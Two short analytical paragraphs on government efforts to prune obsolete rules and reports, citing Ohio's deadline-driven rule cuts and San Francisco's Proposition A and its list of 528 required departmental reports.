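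Outside pressure seems to have made officials cut more, but it did not make them cut the right things. Ohio's agencies faced a deadline and a penalty, yet Husted's favorite examples were still rules about telegraphs. A numerical target encourages officials to make the easiest deletions, so a legislature that wanted to reach protected interests would have to name them. Proposition A would instead require San Francisco to convene a new task force every ten years, starting in 2035, so reformers would not have to win a campaign each time just to get a review.

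Nobody outside government commissioned these searches, but the results could be just as useful to outsiders. Mandelman argued for the San Francisco ordinance partly because departments that fail to produce a required report are technically breaking the law, even if the report is pointless. The city attorney used the list of 528 reports to decide which duties to remove. A residents' group could have used the same list to find and demand missing reports.
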